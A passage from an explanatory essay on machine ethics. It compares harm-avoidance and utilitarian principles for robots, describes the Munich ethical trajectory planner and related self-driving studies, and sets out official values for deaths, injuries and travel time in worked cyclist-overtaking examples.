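| Injuries and fire | Remove harm | X, XC, XE, XCE, XEC |
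| Injuries and fire | Harm avoidance | None |

On the single scale, the robot may begin with either the people or the fire. The two orders must have the same score, so a slightly larger penalty for injuries would rule out starting with the fire. Limarga and colleagues see no straightforward way to set that penalty. Their lexical version, in the third row, avoids the problem by first choosing the safest plans and then selecting the best of those for the building.

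The harm-avoidance principle rejects every plan when both the injuries and the fire count as harms. The robot has to evacuate people first to prevent injuries, but it has to fight the fire first to remove the harm to the building. Each harm is avoidable on its own, so the exception for unavoidable harms doesn't apply. The sizes of the harms make no difference because a fact is either harmful or not, so the principle would also reject every plan if the choice were between a scorched ceiling and fifty injured people.

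If the extinguisher breaks, every remaining plan leaves the fire burning, so the fire becomes an unavoidable harm. E and EC are then permissible. The robot may therefore save the employees only if it has no working extinguisher.

### Five principles and fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues prove which of 15 properties each principle has. Eight of the properties come from ethics and seven from social choice theory.

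| Property | Meaning | Principles that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans with the same final state get the same verdict | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permissible one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | If a plan is permissible, so is any that is at least as good | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Independence | A permissible plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives | Hedonism |
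| Beneficence | A permissible plan improves on the initial state | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Only facts that the plan makes true affect the verdict | No new harm |
| Negative responsibility | Only initial facts that stay true affect the verdict | Remove harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any that leaves no other harms | The three harm principles |
| Consistency preservation | If any plans are available, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
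| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | All five |
| Cut | Dropping impermissible plans makes no permissible plan impermissible | All five |
| Aizerman | Dropping impermissible plans makes no impermissible plan permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Chernoff | A permissible plan stays permissible on any shorter list that includes it | All five |
| Sen | If two lists share a permissible plan, any plan permissible on their overlap is permissible on both | All five |
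| Arrow | If a shorter list keeps some permissible plans, exactly those are permissible on it | All five |

Only the utilitarian principle always permits a plan when any is available, because even if every plan makes things worse, one of them is the least bad. This is an advantage for a robot in a burning building, where standing still is also a choice. Limarga and colleagues doubt that every ethical principle should have this property, because sometimes all the options may be wrong. In the broken extinguisher case, removing plans that were already impermissible made two others permissible, so harm avoidance lacks the Aizerman property.

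The ten properties the table lists for utilitarianism concern how a principle uses its measure of goodness, not what the measure includes, so they don't show that a utilitarian robot counts people fairly. Limarga and colleagues say impartiality follows from giving the same verdict to plans with the same final state. But Gips's egoist also does this, although he gives everyone else a weight of 0. A robot that maximised the number of goats in Texas would have all ten properties too.

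### Writing rules as penalties

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that utility functions can express rule-based ethics. The designer scores each possible history by the number and severity of the rules the agent breaks in it. If every option breaks a rule, the agent picks the least serious violation. With a penalty of 10 for injuries and 3 for the fire, the robot in the burning building would evacuate the employees first. But the designer has to choose these penalties, and harm avoidance had seemed attractive partly because it needs no such numbers.

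Hibbard claims that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the equivalent result for finite sets. The hospital robot is a simple example. For an urgent delivery, each of its two goals could score 2 points, annoyance -1 and danger -6. Asking achieves one goal, and sounding the horn achieves both.

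| Place | Ask | Horn |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the theatre | 2 | 2 + 2 - 1 = 3 |
| Next to the theatre | 2 | 2 + 2 - 1 - 6 = -3 |

The robot makes the same choices as under the lexical ranking, because the penalty for danger is larger than anything the lower levels can contribute.

Penalties reproduce the ranking of known outcomes, but when outcomes are uncertain they replace absolute priority with an exchange rate. If the horn has a probability p of causing danger, its expected utility is 3 - 6p, and the robot will use it whenever p is below 1/6. Raising the penalty to 6,000 lowers that limit to 1/6,000, but the robot still accepts some risk. A robot that ranked expected danger first would never accept any extra risk. Absolute priority would keep Rosa's robot in its dock, so many designers may prefer the exchange rate.

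Hibbard accepts this consequence. He derives preferences among gambles by averaging the scores of outcomes, which guarantees continuity. He points out that an agent that violates continuity can still make decisions, although those decisions may change in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

The restriction to countable sets also matters because no utility function can represent a lexical ranking of two continuous quantities, a standard result cited in *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025). Suppose a robot ranks plans by safety and uses comfort only to break ties. At each level of safety, high comfort would need a higher utility than low comfort, which leaves an interval between the two. Intervals for different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because a safer plan must always score higher. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but a continuous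 scale has more levels of safety than there are fractions. A digital robot avoids this problem because its sensors have only finitely many readings.

Penalties are more limited when a robot learns from a reward for each step instead of a score for the whole history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward of this kind can express almost none of the multi-objective tasks the paper examines.

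A penalty for each lie also lets the robot tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, just as a penalty for each killing it commits lets it commit one murder to prevent two. A single penalty for any number of lies doesn't help, because after the first lie the robot has no reason to stop.

Double effect is harder to encode because whether a death is a means depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a tram hits a man on a side track and stops. In one version its brakes would have stopped it anyway, and in the other only his body keeps it from going round a loop and killing five people. The same events occur in both, but only in the second is his death a means of saving the five. Hibbard answers critics who say that utilitarianism ignores intentions by arguing that we infer people's intentions from what they do and say, which a history can include. But his histories record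 the agent's actions and observations, so unless the robot has observed the brakes, its utility function must give both versions the same score.

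## How does a self-driving car score its possible manoeuvres?

A self-driving car that gave safety absolute priority would never drive, because driving always puts somebody at risk. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. To drive at all, the car's software has to weigh the risks to different people against each other and against the benefit of getting somewhere.

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides how the car will move. Many planners score possible manoeuvres with a cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. The planner calculates a cost for each of many possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. A trajectory is a path together with the speed along it, so braking gently and braking hard on the same stretch of road are different trajectories.

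### From prediction to choice

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have published a planner of this kind, including its code. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out to distribute risk fairly among all road users instead of just protecting the people in the car. Their planner runs in a loop:

1. Predict where the other road users will go.
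2. Generate a range of trajectories that the car could follow from its present position.
3. For each trajectory, estimate how likely each road user is to be in a collision and how much harm it would do.
4. Discard any trajectory that breaks a basic requirement, such as a limit on risk, unless all of them do.
5. Add up the costs of each remaining trajectory and choose the one with the lowest total.
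6. Follow it for one time step, then start again.

For each road user, a neural network predicts a most likely path and a bell-shaped distribution of other possible positions around it. The planner then calculates the probability that the car will collide with that road user at each moment. Geisslinger and colleagues model only uncertainty about other people's movements, but a real car may also get a cyclist's current position wrong or fail to follow its plan exactly.

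The loop has to run quickly. The software at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, predicts about eight seconds ahead and recalculates its predictions every tenth of a second, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. A car that replans at that rate carries out only the start of most trajectories it chooses.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The risk to a cyclist changes as the car approaches and passes, but the Munich planner needs one number per trajectory, so it uses the highest value. Adding up the risk at every moment would count the same crash several times, because a car that overlaps with a bicycle after 2 seconds probably still does after 2.1. The drawback is that driving right beside a cyclist for ten seconds can score the same as passing her in two seconds.

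The limit in step 4 is called the maximum acceptable risk. In the researchers' example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind. As long as at least one trajectory meets all the requirements, the planner adds together the penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress. If none does, perhaps because a crash is likely whatever the car does, it counts only risk. Safety therefore has lexical priority only in an emergency, and the planner otherwise trades it off against comfort and progress. Like the thresholds in earlier examples, the limit can make a tiny difference in risk decisive. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the limit and think society should set it.

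### How much harm would a crash do?

The harm estimate starts with the sudden change in speed that a crash would cause. For a collision between A and B, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² - 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Their relative speed is 30 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2.

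A second formula turns this change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ - c₁Δv - c_area))

The curve has the same S shape as the Ethical Layer's safety score, but Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its constants to American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

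The crash records give the probability of a serious injury or worse, so a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of such an injury, not an injury half as bad as death. The researchers avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But a planner has to weight the two somehow, and this one weights them equally, because a crash that is certain to cause a serious injury scores 1 whether or not the victim survives. The researchers also left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

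### Total risk, differences in risk and worst harm

Once every road user has a risk, the planner has to combine the risks into one cost. Geisslinger and colleagues use three principles for this and then adjust the result for responsibility. With n road users, and Rᵢ and Hᵢ for the risk and harm to person i, the three costs are:

- **Bayes:** J_B = ∑ Rᵢ / n
- **Equality:** J_E = ∑ |Rᵢ - Rⱼ| / (n(n - 1)/2), where the sum runs over every pair of road users
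- **Maximin:** J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1

The Bayes principle is the utilitarian one, because minimising the average risk to a fixed group of people also minimises their total risk. The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks. The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely.

An invented case shows how they differ. A car carrying one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The car can squeeze past the cyclist, swing wide over the centre line, or wait behind her and risk a bump from the car behind. Harm is simplified to a scale from 0 for no injury to 1 for death, and probabilities are in units of one in 100 million.

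| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass wide | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 0 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |

The next table compares the manoeuvres on each principle. It leaves out the division by three (there are three people and three pairs), which doesn't affect how the manoeuvres rank.

| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Summed differences | Worst harm |
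|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Pass wide | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Wait behind | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Waiting has by far the lowest total risk. Passing wide is second, with a slightly lower total than passing closely. If the harm to the cyclist were 0.45 instead of 0.5, passing closely would total 1.8 and passing wide 1.85, so a small error in the harm model can reverse their order.

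Passing wide scores best on equality because it spreads the risk almost evenly, but it puts all three people at greater risk than waiting would. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, that a principle based only on equality can favour an option that is worse for everyone. Geisslinger and colleagues combine equality with other principles. In this example, equality and total risk together would favour passing wide only if equality had more than eight times the weight of total risk.

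If the car scores each manoeuvre by its worst possible harm, waiting again scores best, but passing closely now beats passing wide because a head-on crash is worse than knocking a cyclist down. This score doesn't depend on probability, so it makes no difference that passing closely is four times as likely to hit the cyclist.

Delay can also change the choice. If the planner compares manoeuvres by total risk and adds more than 1.6 units for the time lost behind the cyclist, it will pass wide. The weight it gives to delay relative to risk is therefore as much a part of the car's ethics as the harm scores.

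### Weights and responsibility

A manoeuvre's score is a weighted sum of the three costs. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles the same weight in their tests, but equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. In the cyclist example, the worst harms lie between 0.1 and 0.7, while the risks are around one in 100 million. With γ = 1, the choice of manoeuvre would depend on the worst harm alone.

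A larger γ shrinks the worst-harm term, since a number below 1 gets smaller when raised to a higher power. At γ = 52, the 0.7 for passing wide shrinks to about 0.9 in 100 million, which is comparable with the risks, but the 0.5 for passing closely shrinks so much further that a harm of 0.7 counts about forty million times as much as one of 0.5. The problem is less severe in dangerous situations, where the risks are much higher. Even so, nobody can tell what "equal weights" mean in practice without knowing γ.

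The last term of the formula makes a risk count for less when the person facing it is partly responsible for it. The planner calculates J_R = ∑ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is a person's share of responsibility (at least 0 and less than 1), and subtracts it with the same weight as the Bayes cost. A road user can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, brought a heavy motor vehicle onto the road, or had room to avoid a collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash.

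To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each road user could physically reach without breaking the law. Someone who would have to leave that area to collide with the car counts as responsible. If the cyclist is breaking the rules and her share is 0.5, the total for passing closely falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and the total for passing wide from 1.9 to 1.65, so passing closely now scores better.

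This departs from act utilitarianism, on which a careless person's injury is as bad as anyone else's. But the researchers defend it partly by its consequences. If pedestrians know that self-driving cars always stop, some may step out in front of them on purpose, and a discount might discourage that. The researchers accept that the planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

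The discount works as intended only if the program divides J_R by the number of road users, as it does J_B. The formula in the 2022 preprint omits this division. With three road users and a share of 0.5, an extra unit of risk to the cyclist would then add a third of a unit to the cost through J_B and subtract half a unit through J_R. Together, these two terms would lower the cost of a manoeuvre when it put her at more risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to rule out.

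### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The scenarios are set on city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers compared an ethical planner that used the principles above, a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. They switched off the responsibility discount because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

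Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, or slightly more, while other road users faced much less. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most but still had the highest risks, because a crash does them more harm.

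In the simulated crashes, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, although they were the people the ethical planner had seemed to help most. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Repeating the experiment on all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor, according to the code's page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

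Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, reran the planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios and compared it with their own version. Their version adds a further penalty for trajectories with a high total risk and uses an improved prediction network.

| Result | Original planner | Wei and Wang's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
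| Harm to the self-driving car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to everyone else | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users (part of the row above) | 3.11 | 3.45 |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, rose by 11%. Wei and Wang suspect that they gave the new cost too much weight. If so, this is the kind of result that critics of aggregation object to. The predictions changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

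Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner on philosophical grounds in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As later researchers summarise it, they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example supports the second objection. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but when principles conflict, the weights determine which one prevails, a question that would otherwise have to be settled by argument.

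### Risk from the other driver's seat

The same manoeuvre can look safe from one car and dangerous from another. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. Its sensors track the other car precisely, so it calculates a low risk, but the other driver hasn't seen it and may be about to change lanes.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that estimates the risk to both parties in each possible collision. It calculates the expected severity for its own car, given what it knows about the other road user, and for the other road user, given how well they can predict the self-driving car. The researchers criticise the Munich planner for ignoring such differences. That seems fair for what each road user knows, but less so for severity, since the Munich harm formula already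 gives a cyclist a much higher score than the car that hits her.

They compared three risk costs:

- **egoistic:** the average, over all other road users, of the risk to the self-driving car from colliding with them;
- **altruistic:** the average risk to those other road users from the same collisions;
- **collective:** half the sum of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The collective cost is essentially the utilitarian total, and it counts both sides of every possible collision equally. Each cost adds up the risks over the whole planning period, giving less weight to later moments, so lingering beside a cyclist has a higher cost than passing her quickly. The planner also tries to keep to its route and speed.

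The simulations used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or highway driving. Each scenario ran seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the self-driving car would do. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk to its own car by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%.

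The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. It put its own car at considerable risk without making others consistently much safer than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, it covered up to 11% less distance than the egoistic planner in the same time, and on average came closer to the nearest other vehicle. The collective planner covered at most about 1% less distance there than the egoistic planner. When merging, it travelled slightly further than the egoistic planner if others could easily predict its movements, because it could then take a narrow gap.

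As expected, the planner designed to minimise collective risk did well on that measure. The more useful finding is that its own passengers had to give up little. But that result depends on uncertainty levels that Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand, because methods for estimating what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also didn't react to the car, whereas a real driver surprised by it might brake or swerve.

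### Training a car with the same costs

A car can also learn from these costs during training instead of calculating them for each trajectory on the road. For *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, and tested it on 75 others. Several times a second, the agent chose a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and ordinary control software steered the car.

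The agent earned rewards for speed and progress, 25 points for arriving, and penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Separately, it had to keep a risk cost below a fixed limit. In ethical mode, this was a weighted sum of the Bayes, equality and maximin costs. In selfish mode, it was the average risk to the agent's own car. A standard agent had the rewards but no risk cost. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks were:

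| Training | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

Ethical training appeared to protect even the car's own passengers better than selfish training did. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits everyone, whereas Tolksdorf and colleagues found that it makes the car slightly less safe. Using the same limit for both agents may explain part of the difference. The ethical cost includes the worst harm and other people's risks, which are higher, so keeping it below 0.6 probably requires more caution than keeping the selfish cost below 0.6. With the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish agent was safer for its own car (0.025 against 0.031) but still more dangerous for others (0.119 against 0.099).

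The training method mattered at least as much as the cost function. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin made the agent practise on them more often, and they gave its network a memory of recent events. They also trained versions that lacked one of these features, and in five of six comparisons those versions put other road users at *higher* risk in ethical mode than in selfish mode. Even with the right cost function, a designer still has to check what the agent has learned.

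In one test scenario, which resembles the invented case, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent and the versions with a missing feature all tried to squeeze past. The full ethical agent stayed behind, and the risk to others never rose above about 0.1. All the agents had the same extra penalty for hitting a cyclist, so it can't explain the difference. However, the risk calculation used the cyclist's actual recorded path with some random noise added, which is better information than a car on the road would have.

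### What the operators have published

Companies that run driverless vehicles have disclosed much less about their planners. Because the United States has no federal performance standard for such vehicles, developers largely decide for themselves when theirs are safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Outsiders know very little about how they make that decision.

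Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* how Aurora's self-driving trucks choose between manoeuvres. One part of the software proposes many possible behaviours, and another part scores them. The truck begins to follow the one with the highest score, and the process repeats many times a second. The software learns how to score behaviours mainly from expert human driving. Training searches for a reward function that makes the experts' actions as probable as possible. In the standard version of this method, a trajectory's probability is proportional to e^reward, so one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

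Such a reward measures how closely a trajectory resembles good driving, not how much harm it might do. Skilled drivers seldom crash, so their driving provides little information about which of two crashes is worse. Aurora adds fixed rules for rare situations where examples are scarce or misleading. For instance, the truck must not leave the roadway, and it must not avoid one expected collision by causing another. Taken literally, the second rule would forbid swerving into an empty parked car to miss a pedestrian, even though a planner that minimised total harm would do so. Aurora also requires the truck always to obey clear traffic laws, but points out that the law can't specify how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in.

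Waymo's system likewise combines learning with checks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model trained in simulation with rewards and penalties generates trajectories, and a separate layer in the car verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block one that risks a collision. Another program, the Critic, looks for faults ranging from unsafe driving to uncomfortable braking. Neither document gives the size of the rewards and penalties, or says whether an injury to a passenger counts the same as one to a pedestrian.

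Tesla relies more heavily on imitation. Tesla's *Article 39*, which describes the company's supervised driving system, says that a neural network imitates good human drivers and that the system chooses a trajectory by "continuous probabilistic optimization", but it doesn't say what the system optimises. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports the company's view that the network learns subtle value judgements from human driving. If so, the trade-offs are encoded in the network, and Tesla may have no separate list of weights to publish.

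Zoox almost certainly uses explicit costs, although it hasn't published them. Its job advertisement *Manager Cost Integration* describes a team that quantifies safety, comfort and progress for motion planning. A 2024 Zoox patent, listed by Justia, describes a training reward that depends on the speed, angle and contact area of an impact, much like the Munich harm formula. The patent doesn't prove that Zoox uses this method.

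Zoox has published a standard for its whole fleet. The company estimates how many miles its cars would drive per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to anyone involved, and requires the results to be significantly better than those of human drivers (Zoox, 2026). The Next Web (2026) notes that the document doesn't define "significantly" or give the fleet's current figures. The three rates are separate, so Zoox doesn't have to say how many injuries are as bad as one death, but a planner that scores trajectories with a single number needs a figure for this.

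Zoox also has an independent collision checker, which can intervene if the planned trajectory looks unsafe. The company also tests how the car handles rare emergencies, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists, and requires it to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. But the fleet's overall injury rate can't show how the planner treats different people. If a new cost function spared ten passengers an injury and injured ten cyclists instead, the rate would stay the same.

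## What numbers should harms and delays in traffic receive?

In the cyclist example, harm was scored from 0 for no injury to 1 for death, but nothing specified how much delay is as bad as a given risk. Transport departments face the same question when they decide whether a safer junction justifies its cost or the slower journeys it causes. Many put a money value on both harm and delay.

Riesenberg (2026), in *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, works through a hypothetical case for applicants to a US grant programme. Trains at a level crossing hold up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes on average, and seven people have died there in ten years. A bridge would prevent both the delays and the deaths. The time saved is worth

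2/60 hours × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people per car × $21.80 per hour × 365 days = $403,155 a year

and the deaths prevented are worth 0.7 × $13.7 million = $9.59 million a year. Here the deaths outweigh the delays by 24 to 1. For a car behind a cyclist the two are much closer, so the choice depends more on the exact values.

### What preventing a death is worth

The $13.7 million in Riesenberg's example is a value of a statistical life, the amount a public body assigns to preventing one expected death. The US figure has since risen to $14.2 million in 2025 prices, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

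People often misunderstand the name "value of a statistical life". The figure puts a price on small reductions in risk, not on anybody's life. In an example from the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, someone would pay $1,000 to lower her annual risk of death by one in 10,000. Her value of a statistical life is then $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million for a change that should save one of them, though nobody knows which one.

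In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead, which assigned almost no cost to the death of a retired person. The present US figure comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and the difference shows how much money workers accept for the extra risk. In 2013 the department averaged nine such studies, whose estimates ran from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million, and got $9.1 million. It had excluded two other estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. It has since raised the figure in line with prices and earnings.

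Wage studies are a weak basis for a car's cost function. Workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs, and the studies leave out children and pensioners, who also cross roads. A roofer is paid for the risk he takes, but a cyclist gets nothing for the risk a passing car imposes on her. Hansson would say that her right not to be exposed to risk must be considered separately.

The department assumes that people will pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk, but this fails when the payment is a large part of their income. The value of a statistical life is therefore better suited to routine driving, where the risks are a few in 100 million, than to an emergency in which someone has an even chance of dying.

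Richer people can pay more for safety, so a separate value for each person would give them more protection. The US Department of Transportation avoids this by using one value for everybody, whatever their age or income. The department (2024) doesn't recommend extra weights for poorer people, because analysts would need detailed data on the incomes of everyone a project affects. It thinks national averages deal with at least part of the problem.

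Great Britain uses a much lower figure than the United States. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* lists £2,411,659 for each person killed. Despite its title, the table uses 2023 prices. The British figure is about $3 million, compared with a US figure of $13.2 million for 2023. Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs* explains that the British figure even includes the pain and grief of the victim, relatives and friends, as well as direct economic costs such as lost output and medical treatment.

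Britain has also based its values on willingness to pay since 1993, according to the Department for Transport's *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain*. The American value of preventing a death is more than four times the British one. Americans are unlikely to be that much more averse to dying, so much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Some of the British evidence is old. The estimates of human costs come from a 1999 study and those of lost output from work in 1993 and 1995, according to *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* by TRL, a transport research company. TRL also found that the method underestimates what young casualties would have earned and doesn't properly count the delays that crashes cause to other road users.

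### Injuries as fractions of a death

Departments have less evidence on what people would pay to avoid each type of injury, so the US department values injuries as fractions of a death. It gets the fractions from quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in poor health counts as a fraction of a healthy year. Suppose someone with 40 healthy years ahead of her suffers an injury that makes each of them worth 0.9 of a healthy year. She loses the equivalent of 4 healthy years, so the injury counts as a tenth of a death.

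| Injury level | Fraction of a death | Injuries that equal one death |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 1.7 |

The fractions are averages, so they leave out what an injury means to a particular person, such as a broken finger to a violinist. Broader categories lose even more information. In the European approach that EUROCONTROL's *Value of a statistical injury* follows, "serious" covers the third to fifth rows of the table, although on the US scale a critical injury counts almost six times as much as a serious one.

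Official values also vary widely between countries. *An analysis of official road crash cost estimates in European countries* compared 31 countries and found that the value of preventing a death ranged from €0.7 million to €3.0 million, after adjusting for differences in price levels. A serious injury was valued at between 2.5% and 34% of a death, so one death equals 40 serious injuries at the lower end and about three at the upper end. A self-driving car that used each country's official values would therefore weigh the same harms differently in different countries.

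The Munich planner scores a serious injury like a death, which doesn't match any of these scales. A serious injury would score about a tenth as much as a death on the US scale and about a ninth as much on the British one.

Quality-adjusted life years could also replace the single value for a death. A 20-year-old pedestrian would then count several times as much as an 80-year-old, because the younger one has more years to lose. The US department uses these years only to compare injuries with death, and it assigns the same value to a death at every age.

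### What a minute is worth

*Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (White, 2016) gives three reasons for valuing time saved on a journey. People could use the time for work, they could enjoy it as leisure, and the journey itself may be unpleasant. For business trips, the department values an hour at what it costs the employer. For personal trips, it uses studies of how people choose between, say, a toll road and a slower free one, and scales the result to median household income.

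The US Department of Transportation recommends valuing travel time, in 2023 prices, at $19.40 an hour for personal trips and $33.50 for business trips. Time spent walking, cycling, standing or waiting is valued at $38.80 an hour, twice the personal rate. By these values, a car does more harm than good if it makes a pedestrian stand at the kerb for ten seconds to save its only passenger ten seconds on a personal trip.

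These averages leave out differences between travellers that matter for self-driving cars. White notes that saving time is worth less to travellers who can work on the way. A robotaxi's passenger can answer emails while the driver behind her has to steer, so a minute of his time may be worth more than a minute of hers. The hourly values also leave out reliability. A delay that makes someone miss a train does him far more harm than the lost time in traffic alone.

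Some researchers have suggested that people hardly benefit from saving a few seconds of travel time, so small savings should perhaps count for nothing. White rejects this because nobody has found a convincing threshold, and because the effect of any large project consists of many small changes. The department therefore values every second equally and adds up all travellers' time.

### The cyclist example in dollars

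With these values, a planner can compare the risk of passing the cyclist with the delay of staying behind her. Take round figures of $13 million for a death and $20 for an hour, and suppose that waiting costs 20 seconds. Passing wide had a total risk of 1.9 in 100 million, measured in deaths, so it costs

1.9/100,000,000 × $13,000,000 = $0.247

Waiting costs $0.039 in risk and $0.111 for each of the two people it delays, the car's passenger and the driver behind.

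| Manoeuvre | Risk only | Passenger's delay counts | Both people's delays count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | $0.260 | $0.260 | $0.260 |
| Pass wide | $0.247 | $0.247 | $0.247 |
| Wait behind | $0.039 | $0.150 | $0.261 |

The car waits if the planner counts only the passenger's time, but passes wide if it also counts the driver's. Ignoring the driver's time therefore makes the road safer in this case. Act utilitarianism and the US guidance both require the planner to count it, but a company might reasonably think that it owes a quick journey only to its own customer.

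The result also depends on the values given to a death and to time. With two people delayed, the car goes back to waiting if a death is valued above about $13.9 million, less than the current US figure. But the value of time rises too, and with Riesenberg's $13.7 million and $21.80 an hour the car still passes wide. With the British value of a death, the car passes even with one delayed passenger if her time is worth more than about £7 an hour.

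The injury scale matters even more. In the example, the cyclist's harm was 0.5, between a severe and a critical injury. If she would probably suffer only a serious injury, at 0.105, passing closely costs $0.055 and becomes the cheapest option as soon as anyone's delay counts.

If a bus with 40 people on board is behind the car, waiting costs about $4.59, so the car would pass wide even if doing so were 18 times as dangerous. This is the transmitter room problem with seconds of delay instead of a missed football match. At these rates, 117 million people each losing 20 seconds is as bad as one death. The exchange looks less strange when we add up the lost time, which is 650,000 hours, or about 74 years. Someone who believes in the separateness of persons will reply that no single person in the traffic loses 74 years.

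### What the car doesn't know

The dollar values are useful only if the car can predict who will be hurt and how badly. The severity of a pedestrian's injuries depends on impact speed and the pedestrian's age. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of dying is 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph. A 70-year-old hit at 25 mph has about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

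An accurate harm estimate would therefore include age, and the car would leave older people more room. If it also counted the years of life each person could lose, it would leave them less room. The Munich researchers excluded age, which is simpler and probably fairer but makes the predictions less accurate.

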